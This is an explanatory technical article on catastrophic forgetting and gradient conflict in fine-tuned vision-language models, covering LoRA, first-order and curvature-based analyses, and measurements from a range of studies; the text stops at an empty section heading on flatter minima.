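# Gradient conflict and catastrophic forgetting in the fine-tuning of vision-language models

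## Vision-language models, fine-tuning and task sequences

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs match pictures to captions, and others take a picture and a question and write an answer. Developers first pretrain a VLM on a very large, general collection of data, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples to make it good at something in particular. When they fine-tune a model on one task after another, it often gets worse at the earlier tasks and at things it could do before any fine-tuning. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. One suspected cause is gradient conflict, where the weight change that improves performance on one task worsens it on another.

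In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained three families of open VLMs on five tasks in sequence: naming bird species, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in images and reading clocks. By the end, the models had often lost much of what they had learned about birds.

Catastrophic forgetting was known long before VLMs. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, since the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found severe forgetting when they trained a small network on the addition facts that involve a one, then on those that involve a two. After a single round of the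 twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. They called the effect catastrophic interference because people forget far less than this. Roger Ratcliff found the same effect in models of recognition memory in 1990. A network that loses the first task in sequential training can learn both when the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity. The underlying trade-off is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, a term from Stephen Grossberg's work in the early 1980s. A network must change to learn something new, but those changes can disrupt what it already knows.

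### Two kinds of model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (OpenAI, 2021) introduced CLIP, the standard contrastive VLM. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length in a shared embedding space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss is low when each diagonal entry is large compared with the other entries in its row and column.

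The trained model can classify birds without further training. The user writes a caption for each species, such as "a photo of an indigo bunting", and picks the caption whose vector is nearest to the image's. Fine-tuning on birds can make the model worse at classifying cars and furniture, even if neither appears in the fine-tuning data, because moving the image vectors also changes their distances to the captions for those objects.

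A generative VLM generates its answer as text and usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. In the first LLaVA model, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector is a single matrix that converts features from CLIP's image encoder into vectors of the size that the language model, Vicuna, uses for words. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a slightly larger projector, with two layers, merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one visual token (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An image of 448 by 448 pixels therefore becomes 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens, which enter the language model alongside the question's tokens.

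The language model is a stack of blocks with the same design. Each position in the sequence carries a vector, and each block adds two corrections to it:

- Attention moves information between positions. From the vectors x the block computes queries Q = xW_Q, keys K = xW_K and values V = xW_V. It compares queries with keys to get the weights A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k), where d_k is the length of a key, and adds the mixture (AV)W_O. This is how the details of a beak can reach the position where the answer starts.
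- The MLP, or feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It computes (φ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down, where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The same blocks and final layer produce bird names, counts and diagnoses, so no part of the network is used only for birds.

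This three-part design is still common but no longer universal. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists several recent models that include images in pretraining, including Kimi K3, whose vision encoder starts from random weights. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison with language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They found that an encoder trained from scratch with the rest of the model did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute. Most experiments on forgetting use models, often with 2 to 8 billion parameters, that are assembled from separately pretrained parts. Their findings about which part to leave unchanged may not carry over to models whose parts are trained together from the start.

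### Loss, gradient and step

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a generative VLM, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct answer token, summed over the answer. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

The gradient is a vector with one entry for each weight in the model. Each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little while the others stayed put. To reduce the loss, the training program moves the weights the opposite way:

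θ_new = θ − ηg

Here θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. With two weights, a gradient of (3, −4) and a learning rate of 0.01, the weights change by (−0.03, +0.04). The loss should fall by about η times the squared length of the gradient, or 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. This estimate assumes the slope of the loss is constant, so it holds only for small steps. It also covers only the loss used to compute the gradient, and the formula doesn't include the loss on any other task.

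In practice, the training program averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and an optimizer such as Adam rescales it for each weight separately. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) describes typical settings from LLaVA 1.5. The first stage trains only the projector, with a learning rate of 0.001. The second stage trains the projector and the language model together on batches of 128 examples, with a learning rate of 0.00002, fifty times smaller.

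### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For a model with billions of weights, this takes a lot of memory because Adam stores extra numbers for each weight it trains. Each new task also produces another complete copy of the model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and learns an addition to it:

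W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16. One of the MLP matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has dimensions 3,584 and 18,944, so it holds 67,895,296 weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (3,584 + 18,944) = 360,448 weights, about 0.5 per cent of that number.

B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed. In a task sequence, developers commonly merge the matrices this way after each task and start a new pair for the next, as Srivastava and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues cut training memory for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

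LoRA saves memory, but this does not by itself protect old skills. The low rank restricts the directions in which W can change, but not how far W moves along them. An old task is safe from the change to this matrix only if its inputs x satisfy BAx = 0, and ordinary LoRA training does nothing to ensure this.

### Joint training and task sequences

If the developer has the bird, counting and medical data all at once, the obvious course is to mix them. Each step of joint training can then use the average of three gradients, all computed at the same weights:

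θ_new = θ − η(g_birds + g_counting + g_medical)/3

The three gradients may conflict, but each contributes to the weight update. If bird accuracy starts to fall, the bird loss rises and its gradient pulls the weights back toward values that lower that loss.

In a task sequence, only one task's gradient is available at a time. The developer trains the model on birds until it performs well, then follows g_counting alone from the resulting weights, and then g_medical alone. The bird loss still has a gradient at every step, but the developer can't compute it without bird data, so nothing corrects a step that increases the bird loss.

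Cost is the usual reason for training a model on tasks one after another. Zhu and colleagues estimate that training a new large VLM can take up to millions of dollars and weeks of work, which makes starting over for each new skill unattractive. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry still tend to retrain from scratch on all their data every so often, partly because further joint training of an existing model often gives unsatisfactory results. Privacy rules can make retraining on all the data impossible. A hospital may let a developer train on its scans but forbid keeping them, so the scans are gone by the time the next task arrives. New domains are another reason, because developers can't mix in data for a task that has not come up yet.

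Pretraining data is an even harder case. Developers of open models often do not release it, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that even when they do, there may be too much of it to work out what to revisit. A developer who has the bird, counting and medical datasets can train on them together instead of in sequence. But the model was pretrained first, on data the developer does not have, so even a single round of fine-tuning is the second step of a sequence.

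A sequentially trained VLM that performs worse than a jointly trained one has not necessarily forgotten anything, although researchers usually treat joint training as the ceiling for sequential methods and interpret the gap as forgetting. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image datasets at random into four similar chunks and trained a network on one chunk after another, saving a copy after each. They then pooled the features of all four copies and trained a simple classifier on top, so that nothing learned at any stage could be lost. A network trained on the accumulated data still did better. They attribute the difference to patterns that only become worth learning when the network sees the chunks together. The experiments used image classifiers, and a pool of saved copies is an imperfect stand-in for one model that never forgets.

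### What a fine-tuned model can lose

After the counting stage, the example model may name fewer birds correctly than it did at the end of the bird stage, which is earlier-task forgetting. It may also have become worse at reading charts or scanned documents, which it could do when it was downloaded and which the developer never trained it on. This loss of pretrained abilities is easier to miss, because a developer who tests only birds, counting and medicine will never see it.

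Forgetting of earlier fine-tuning tasks and loss of general ability can differ a lot in size. Zhu and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on five tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.2 percentage points from its level just after each was learned, while the average score on eight general benchmarks outside the training fell by 17.5 points. For LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, the two drops were close, at 25.9 and 27.4 points.

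Some of the forgetting can happen before anyone teaches the model about birds, because turning a language model into a VLM is itself a round of training on new data. Srivastava and colleagues used the LLaVA 1.5 recipe to convert nine language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Afterward, five did worse on language tests and four did better. The declines were mainly on a test of text generation and were typically larger in the smaller models.

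Freezing the language model prevents it from forgetting how to handle text. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between a frozen vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. The model's answers to text-only prompts cannot change, because text never passes through the projector. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, rose from 42.3% to 56.8% when the image was provided. Accuracy on puzzles that require comparing several images rose by less than two points, possibly because the training data contained only single images.

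Accuracy is also a coarse gauge. Suppose the original model, asked whether a photo shows a bird, gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and after the counting stage the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is still "yes", so accuracy has not moved, but the model has. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on the shift by averaging, over the outcomes of the first distribution, the logarithm of the ratio between the old and the new probability:

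KL(old ‖ new) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Their order matters, and swapping old and new in the same example gives about 0.31. For a written answer, researchers compute the divergence at each token, over the whole vocabulary, and average the results.

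## What it means for two tasks' gradients to conflict

When the developer trains the example model on counting, each step may lower the bird loss, raise it or leave it nearly unchanged. For a small step, the outcome depends on the directions and lengths of the two tasks' gradients.

### The first-order rule

Take two tasks, A and B, whose losses have gradients g_A and g_B at the same weights θ. A training step for A changes the weights by −ηg_A. Multiplying each entry of g_B by the change in its weight, then adding up over all the weights, gives the approximate change in B's loss:

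L_B(θ − ηg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η g_A·g_B

The dot denotes the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The step for A also lowers B's loss if the inner product is positive, but raises it if the inner product is negative, in which case the two gradients conflict. The inner product is the same in either order, so when a small step for A raises B's loss, a step for B at the same learning rate raises A's loss by the same amount.

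Like the earlier estimate for a single loss, the rule holds only for small steps. The second-order effects it omits matter most once the model has learned B well and g_B is close to zero.

Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, tested the rule on Janus-Pro, an open model that both answers questions about images and generates images from text. They took gradient steps on image generation and compared the predicted change in the image-understanding loss with the actual change. The correlation was 0.84, so the rule predicted the effect of single steps well but not exactly.

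The inner product grows with the length of either gradient, which makes it hard to compare across models. Researchers therefore usually report the cosine similarity, which divides the lengths out:

cos(g_A, g_B) = g_A·g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. At zero the gradients are orthogonal, and a small step for one task leaves the other's loss unchanged to first order. The cosine has the same sign as the inner product, so it shows whether the gradients conflict, but not how much a step for one task will harm the other.

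The rule also assumes that the step follows the gradient, but the Adam optimizer's steps do not. Suppose g_A = (10, 1) and g_B = (1, −5). Their inner product is 10 − 5 = 5, so they do not conflict. But on its first step Adam divides each entry of g_A by its own size, which changes the direction to (1, 1). The inner product of this direction with g_B is 1 − 5 = −4, so B's loss rises. Researchers generally measure the raw gradients, so their figures describe the tasks more directly than they describe the optimizer's steps.

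### Why the lengths matter

An example with two weights shows how much the gradients' lengths matter. Let g_A = (1, 0), g_B = (−0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1. Both gradients have length 1, so their inner product and cosine are both −0.6. In the table's second case, A's gradient has the same direction but is ten times as long.

| A's gradient | Direction of the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
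|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | g_A alone | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| (1, 0) | g_A + g_B = (0.4, 0.8) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (10, 0) | g_A + g_B = (9.4, 0.8) | −9.40 | +0.50 |

A step that uses only A's gradient raises B's loss, but a step along the sum of the gradients lowers both losses, even though the gradients conflict, because B's gradient lowers B's loss by more than A's gradient raises it. In the last row, the cosine is still −0.6, but A's gradient is so much larger than B's that B's loss rises by 0.5.

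In general, a step along the sum changes B's loss by −η(‖g_B‖² + g_A·g_B). When the cosine is negative, the step raises B's loss only if A's gradient is longer than B's by a factor of more than 1/|cos|, or about 1.67 in the example. Two gradients of equal length can't harm either task this way, because even if they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the parameters don't change.

In joint training, then, conflict is harmful mainly when the gradients differ in length. But when the tasks are trained in sequence, the developer has no bird gradient to add while training on counting, so the first row of the table applies and any conflict raises the bird loss.

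### Measurements on multimodal models

*Multimodal Instruction Tuning with Conditional Mixture of LoRA* (Shen, Xu et al., 2024) reports one of the earlier measurements of task interference in a VLM, comparing six tasks on a LLaVA model fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA. The interference score of task j on task i is the drop in i's loss after a step on j's data, divided by the drop after an equally long step on i's own data. A score of 1 means that j's data helps i as much as i's own data does, and a negative score means that j's data harms i.

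The most striking value was −7.3, for the effect of PACS on a task built from COCO's everyday scenes. PACS involves classifying photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Taken at face value, the figure means that a step on PACS raised the COCO loss about seven times as much as a step on COCO lowered it.

A small denominator inflates the score of −7.3. Under the first-order rule, the gradient lengths cancel, and the score becomes one average cosine divided by another. The numerator can't go below −1, so the denominator must be within about 0.14 of zero for at least some COCO batches. This means their gradients were barely aligned with those from other COCO batches. The score also covers only LoRA's A matrices in the fifth layer's self-attention. In the same layer's MLP, PACS helped a task of reading text in images.

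*HY-WU (Part I)* (Tencent HY Team, 2026) shows a more direct conflict. It computed gradients for a LoRA module in a model that edits images from written instructions, using 200 samples from each of 60 editing tasks. Gradients from samples of one task had a mean cosine of about 0.56 with each other, while the mean for one pair of different tasks was about −0.30. For another pair, the distribution of cosines had one positive and one negative peak, so whether the tasks conflicted depended on which samples were compared.

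The team also trained a single LoRA on deliberately opposite tasks, such as restoring old photos and ageing new ones. Its edits were weak in both directions, while separate LoRAs did each task well. These comparisons use selected examples. Naming birds and counting objects aren't opposites in this sense, so the figures may not apply to VLMs that answer questions.

Models like Janus-Pro offer a test closer to ordinary VLMs because a single language model generates both text tokens for answers and image tokens for pictures. When Zhang and Tang trained both abilities jointly, the two tasks' gradients mostly conflicted after an initial phase, with an average cosine similarity of −0.13.

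Zhang and Tang then traced the conflict to individual tokens. Each task's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so the inner product splits into one term for each pair of a text token and an image token. About 68% of these terms were negative. The negative terms added up to −2.68 and the positive ones to 1.42, for a net inner product of −1.27. The two tasks therefore agreed on a good deal, which a single cosine does not show. Zhang and Tang use the result to argue for a mixture of experts, in which the two tasks share attention but mostly use separate feed-forward networks. They measured the conflict in the original model, without those experts.

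Joint training also gave lower average scores than single-task training on all five of their benchmarks. The score fell from 38.5 to 36.3 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, but by only 0.7 points on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects. Zhang and Tang warn that local conflict and small drops like these don't establish catastrophic forgetting.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, got a very different result with the same model family. They used DPO, a form of preference training in which the model learns to favour the better of two outputs. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the average cosine between the understanding and generation gradients was −0.0001, and 47.5% of the batches had a negative cosine, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the generation gradients were about 14 times as long as the understanding gradients. The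 DPO loss sums the contributions of all tokens, and an image has 576 tokens while an answer has only 30 to 100.

Joint training still hurt the model. Training on understanding alone raised its score for describing images by 0.26 on a six-point scale, and adding generation with equal weight erased that gain. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, barely helped, as expected when there was almost no conflict to remove. Rao and Rachuri blame the difference in length between the two tasks' gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, because reweighting the losses to correct it recovered at most 0.04 of the lost 0.26, which was within the noise.

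*UniSTEM* (2026) describes another case of interference without measurable conflict. Its model interprets electron-microscope images and uses one shared part for four understanding tasks. The model's score on the first task fell after the developers mixed in the others, then recovered. The fall and recovery followed changes in the amount of first-task data in the mix. Tests at four checkpoints after the mixing began found no significantly negative alignment with the first task's gradient. Four checkpoints could miss a brief conflict, but a lasting one should have shown up.

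### Small batches and cosines near zero

A gradient computed from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. The noise in one task's batch is independent of the noise in another's, so it pulls the average cosine toward zero and scatters individual values on both sides of zero.

*MTV* (2026) illustrates the scatter. It trains one vision encoder jointly on several objectives, including matching images to text and estimating depth. The mean gradient cosine was positive for every pair of objectives, ranging from 0.14 to 0.27, but for each pair, 16% to 24% of batches gave a negative cosine. A developer who looked at only one batch could easily report a conflict that does not appear in the average.

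More data gives a steadier estimate of a task's gradient. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), which introduces a method called MERIT for grouping training datasets, compares gradients computed from 200 and 1,000 examples on 100 visual tasks. The two gradients for the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, and using more than 200 examples brought diminishing returns.

Noise is a particular worry with Rao and Rachuri's near-zero result, because each of their gradients came from a single preference pair. They included a sensible control, comparing gradients from different batches of the same task. The average cosine was 0.0405 for understanding and 0.0063 for generation. These values are tiny for gradients of the same task, which shows how noisy the estimates were.

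The control allows a correction for batch noise, though only a rough one because its value for generation is uncertain. If the full-data gradients of the two tasks have cosine c, the expected cosine between noisy batches is about c × √(0.0405 × 0.0063), or 0.016c. A true cosine of −0.13, as Zhang and Tang found, would appear as about −0.002. Rao and Rachuri measured −0.0001 with a standard error of about 0.0002, so the two tasks' gradients look close to orthogonal in the 7-billion-parameter model.

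For the 1-billion-parameter version, they found an average cosine of −0.003, with 80% of the batches negative, which they call mild conflict. If its gradients are as noisy as the larger model's, the same correction puts the true cosine near −0.2. Conflict can therefore be sizeable even when the raw cosine is close to zero, and the same-task comparison is needed to detect it.

The two studies of Janus-Pro may not contradict each other. Zhang and Tang trained the model to predict the correct tokens and took measurements throughout joint training. Rao and Rachuri took their main measurements before DPO began, although they report that the pattern persisted through 1,000 steps. Their generation loss also stayed close to ln 2, the value for a model that can't tell the better image from the worse one. There is little reason to expect a gradient that carries so little information to align or conflict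 with another task's gradient.

### Opposed signs, single layers and converged models

Two gradients can have opposite signs on many weights and still have a positive cosine. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have opposite signs in one of their two entries, but their inner product is 8 and their cosine is 0.8. A small gradient step on either task also lowers the other's loss, because the first weight contributes 9 to the inner product and the second only −1.

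*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found this pattern on a large scale in a text-only Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where the "tasks" were different phrasings of the same instructions. The cosine similarity between their gradients averaged 0.543 and was still positive, at 0.294, for the most divergent pair. Yet for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings had gradients with opposite signs, and the averaged gradient was 19.7% shorter than the individual ones.

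These figures are less alarming than they sound, because both are roughly what a cosine of 0.543 already implies. Two gradients with normally distributed entries and that cosine will have opposite signs on about 32% of their entries. With three such gradients, at least two will differ in sign on about 48% of entries, and the share keeps growing as phrasings are added. Averaging four gradients of equal length at that cosine gives a gradient about 19% shorter than each of them.

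Opposed signs may still matter for consistency even when the gradients don't conflict. Sadrieh merged the gradients from different phrasings of a question so that, for each weight, only those with the winning sign counted. On two small, fully fine-tuned models, this roughly halved how much the score on a question varied with its phrasing, although one of the two lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on two larger models trained with LoRA.

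A positive cosine can also come from a gradient component that all tasks share. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), a theoretical analysis of text-only models, assumes that each gradient is the sum of a shared direction and a task-specific remainder. Supervised fine-tuning averages over answers, so the shared part survives and keeps the cosine positive even for unrelated tasks. The task-specific parts could still conflict, but the first-order rule counts both parts, so the net effect of a small step would be helpful.

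Cancellation also happens between layers, because the inner product for a whole model is the sum of the inner products for its layers. If one layer contributes −2 and the rest contribute +5, the total is +3 and the gradients do not conflict. But if a developer trains only that one layer, the inner product is −2 and they do conflict.

The location of gradient conflict within a model seems to vary. Sadrieh found the lowest cosines in the early layers, and in an 8-billion-parameter model the gap between the first and last layers was 0.27. Rao and Rachuri found no trend across the 30 layers of Janus-Pro, where every layer's cosine was between −0.01 and 0.01. *Gradient-Guided Decoupled Adaptation for Geospatial Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares tasks involving maps and city images. Some pairs of tasks had closely aligned gradients, and others had gradients that were nearly orthogonal or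 in conflict. Most of the gradient was in the vision encoder for some tasks and in the language encoder for others. Two tasks that mostly train different parts of a model will have a cosine near zero because their gradients hardly overlap.

If joint training reaches a minimum of the summed losses, then g_A + g_B = 0. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Strong conflict near the end of joint training is therefore normal.

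*Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concerns prompt tuning, where only a few vectors in the model's text input change. At convergence, the gradient of the task loss conflicted with that of a regulariser, a penalty that restrains the tuning, in all eight cases tested, with cosines from −0.21 to −0.96. The size of the conflict had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how much the paper's remedy helped, though eight cases are too few to rule out a link.

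### Does LoRA make conflict more frequent?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* that tasks' gradients should conflict more often in LoRA than in full fine-tuning. They reason that full fine-tuning can move the weights in so many directions that training can usually find one that suits every task, while LoRA confines the change to a low-rank matrix, which leaves fewer directions to choose from.

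Their evidence comes from RoBERTa-base, a text-only model with 125 million parameters, which they trained on three language tasks at once. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 lifted the average score from 87.8 to 89.2. A version that removes conflicting parts of the gradients did better at every rank, but its lead shrank from 1.3 to 0.7 points. These results fit their argument, but they could also arise simply because a larger adapter can learn more of each task. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the gradients conflict at each rank, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about frequency.

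Geometry alone gives little reason to expect more conflict in fewer dimensions. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a negative inner product half the time, whatever d is. The typical size of their cosine is about 1/√d, which is 0.0017 for the rank-16 LoRA pair worked out earlier for Qwen2.5-VL, with 360,448 weights, and 0.00012 for the full matrix. Fewer dimensions make chance cosines larger, but equally in both directions, and both values are far smaller in magnitude than the −0.13 and −0.30 found in real models.

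LoRA restricts gradients in a specific way. Let G be a task's gradient for the full matrix W' = W + BA. The gradient for LoRA's B matrix is then GAᵀ, and the gradient for its A matrix is BᵀG. Because B starts at zero, A receives no gradient on the first step, so the inner product between the birds and counting gradients depends only on G_birds Aᵀ and G_counting Aᵀ. Averaged over the random starting values of A, this inner product is proportional to that of G_birds and G_counting. At the start, LoRA therefore gives a noisier estimate of the conflict under full fine-tuning, but not one biased toward more conflict. Later in training, A adapts to the data and could increase or decrease the conflict.

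Published measurements also suggest that the number of trainable weights doesn't by itself determine how much tasks conflict. Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, compared two ways of attaching LoRA to LLaMA2-7B, a text-only model, using 16 tasks. The mean cosine between tasks was −0.054 with adapters on individual attention matrices and −0.013 with adapters that run alongside whole blocks, which can work with half as many trainable weights. Tian and colleagues call this a 76% reduction in conflict. The spread was wide in both cases, at 0.20 and 0.17. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the share of negative cosines fell from about 61% to 53%, a much smaller reduction.

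Two less controlled comparisons support the same conclusion. Sadrieh's average cosine was 0.543 in a fully fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model and 0.549 in an 8-billion-parameter model with rank-16 LoRA, although the difference in size makes this comparison less reliable. In the Tencent HY Team's image-editing tests, people preferred a shared LoRA's output to the original model's 51.7% of the time and preferred the fully fine-tuned model's output to the original's 51.5% of the time, so training every weight did not visibly reduce whatever was limiting the shared LoRA.

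A proper test would measure the cosines between task gradients for one model and one set of tasks while changing only the adapter rank, up to full fine-tuning. Without that test, the low-rank bottleneck is a plausible explanation for why small adapters score lower on several tasks at once, but there is no good evidence that small adapters make gradients conflict more often.

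## How sequential training turns interference into forgetting

A common explanation of forgetting starts from gradient conflict. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) uses a version of it. Applied to birds and counting, the argument is:

1. By the first-order rule, a small step for counting raises the bird loss if the two gradients conflict.
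2. The bird and counting gradients do conflict.
3. The developer no longer has the bird data, so no bird gradient pulls the weights back.
4. Many such steps add up to forgetting.

The counting stage updates the weights without the bird gradient, but the two gradients may not conflict when that stage begins. If the developer trained on birds until the loss stopped falling, the bird gradient is close to zero, and so is its inner product with any counting gradient. The first-order rule, which holds for small steps, then predicts almost no harm. The harm comes from second-order effects that the rule leaves out, because the bird loss rises in every curved direction as the weights move away from its minimum.

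### Curvature and the quadratic formula

Suppose a later stage moves the weights by Δθ from where the bird stage left them. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the bird loss:

ΔL_old ≈ g_old·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

H is the Hessian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry records how fast the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves. At a minimum g_old is zero, which leaves only the curvature term:

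ΔL_old ≈ ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) used this formula to bound forgetting at about ½λ‖Δθ‖², where λ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They note that the bound is probably loose for large models, because the parameter change Δθ has so many possible directions that it rarely lines up with that one.

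For example, the loss L_old = ½(10x² + 0.1y²) depends on two weights, x and y. Its minimum is at (0, 0), and its Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1.

| Moves from the minimum | Old loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 along y | 0.05 |
| 1 along x | 5 |
| 1 along x, then 1 along y | 5.05 |
| 1 along x, then 1 more along x | 20 |
| 1 along x, then 1 back | 0 |

A move along x raises the loss a hundred times as much as an equally long move along y. Two equal moves along x raise it by 20, rather than the 10 they would add separately, because the second starts where the loss is already rising. In general, two moves Δ₁ and Δ₂ raise the loss by the sum of their separate increases plus Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂. This extra term is positive when a stage pushes further in a steep direction that an earlier stage already took, so the total increase in loss can grow faster than the number of stages.

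The extra term can also be negative, in which case a later stage undoes some of the damage. Zhu and colleagues found that some of the apparent forgetting in their five-task sequence reversed at later stages, without training on the old data. One possible cause is that later training partly undid earlier weight changes.

### Conflict that training creates

At the old task's minimum in the example, the old gradient is zero, so it can't conflict with the new one. Once the new task has moved the weights to (0.1, 0), the old gradient is HΔθ = (1, 0). If the new task's loss still falls as x grows, its gradient has a negative first entry, so the two gradients conflict.

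The same thing happens whenever training keeps moving the weights in one direction d from the old minimum. The old gradient is then a positive multiple of Hd, where H is the Hessian of the old loss, and the new gradient is a negative multiple of d. Their inner product is negative wherever the old loss curves upward along d. A researcher who finds a negative cosine halfway through the counting stage may be measuring damage that training has already done rather than a conflict that existed from the start.

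Gradients can also conflict completely while causing little or no forgetting. Suppose the developer stops training on the old task at (0, 1), and training on the new task then moves y from 1 to 1.5. The two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but the old loss rises only from 0.05 to about 0.11, which may be too little to change any of the model's answers.

Now suppose training on the old task stops at (−0.2, 0), where its loss is 0.2, and training on the new task then moves x to 1. Both gradients are initially negative along x, so they are aligned, and the first steps also lower the old task's loss. But the weights then pass the old task's minimum, and its loss rises to 5.

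*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* links conflict to curvature in real VLMs. If each dataset has its own best weights nearby, its gradient at a shared starting point is the negative of the Hessian times the displacement from that point to those weights. Directions of high curvature therefore count for more in the gradients. In multimodal models of two sizes, the main directions in which datasets' gradients disagreed partly aligned with the directions of highest curvature, far more than random directions would. So conflict at the starting point can still help identify which weight changes will sharply raise the loss.

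### Tests of the slope and curvature terms

*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured the slope and curvature terms separately in small networks trained on two two-class image tasks in sequence. In networks that learned their tasks to 97–99% accuracy on average, the old task's gradient was only 2% to 7% as long as the new task's when training switched tasks. After 20 steps, the slope term made up 10% to 35% of the two terms' combined size. Forgetting rose with the length of H_old g_new, which measures how strongly the old loss curves along the new task's gradient, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79.

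In a network that reached only 78% accuracy, the old gradient was 38% as long as the new one when the tasks shared outputs and 94% as long when they didn't, and the correlation with H_old g_new fell to between 0.02 and 0.19. Setting the old gradient to zero is reasonable only for tasks that the model has learned well. A VLM that has had one short pass over a difficult medical dataset may not have learned it well enough.

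Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied text-only language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During LoRA training, they made small changes to the weights and recorded how each one affected the model's preference for the correct answer to a question. A first-order model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But all five preregistered predictions about forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest they had checked.

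They then derived upper limits on the chance that the model would forget each fact. A simplified limit, which assumed that the measured responses stay constant during training, failed in 14 of 112 conditions. Every failure involved a fact whose responses had changed by at least as much as its safety margin. The full limit, which allows for such changes, held in every condition but established a low risk of forgetting for fewer facts.

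The conflict explanation has some good evidence too. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) ranks the test questions whose gradients conflict with the new training by how strong the conflict is. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a text-only model, forgot 137 questions from the most conflicted third of one general-knowledge test, but only 4 from the least conflicted third. On a test of medical questions, the figures were 113 and 37.

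This result is compatible with a near-zero gradient for the old task. A task's gradient is an average over its examples, and individual examples can have sizeable gradients that cancel out. Conflict can then help predict which questions a model will forget, even when the average gradient is near zero.

Forgetting also increases with gradient conflict when two tasks require contradictory answers. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) studies a toy electrical network, varying the second task from a copy of the first to its opposite. The network showed no forgetting with the copy and the most with the opposite task, where the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions. Few VLM tasks contradict each other this directly.

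### Do flatter minima help?

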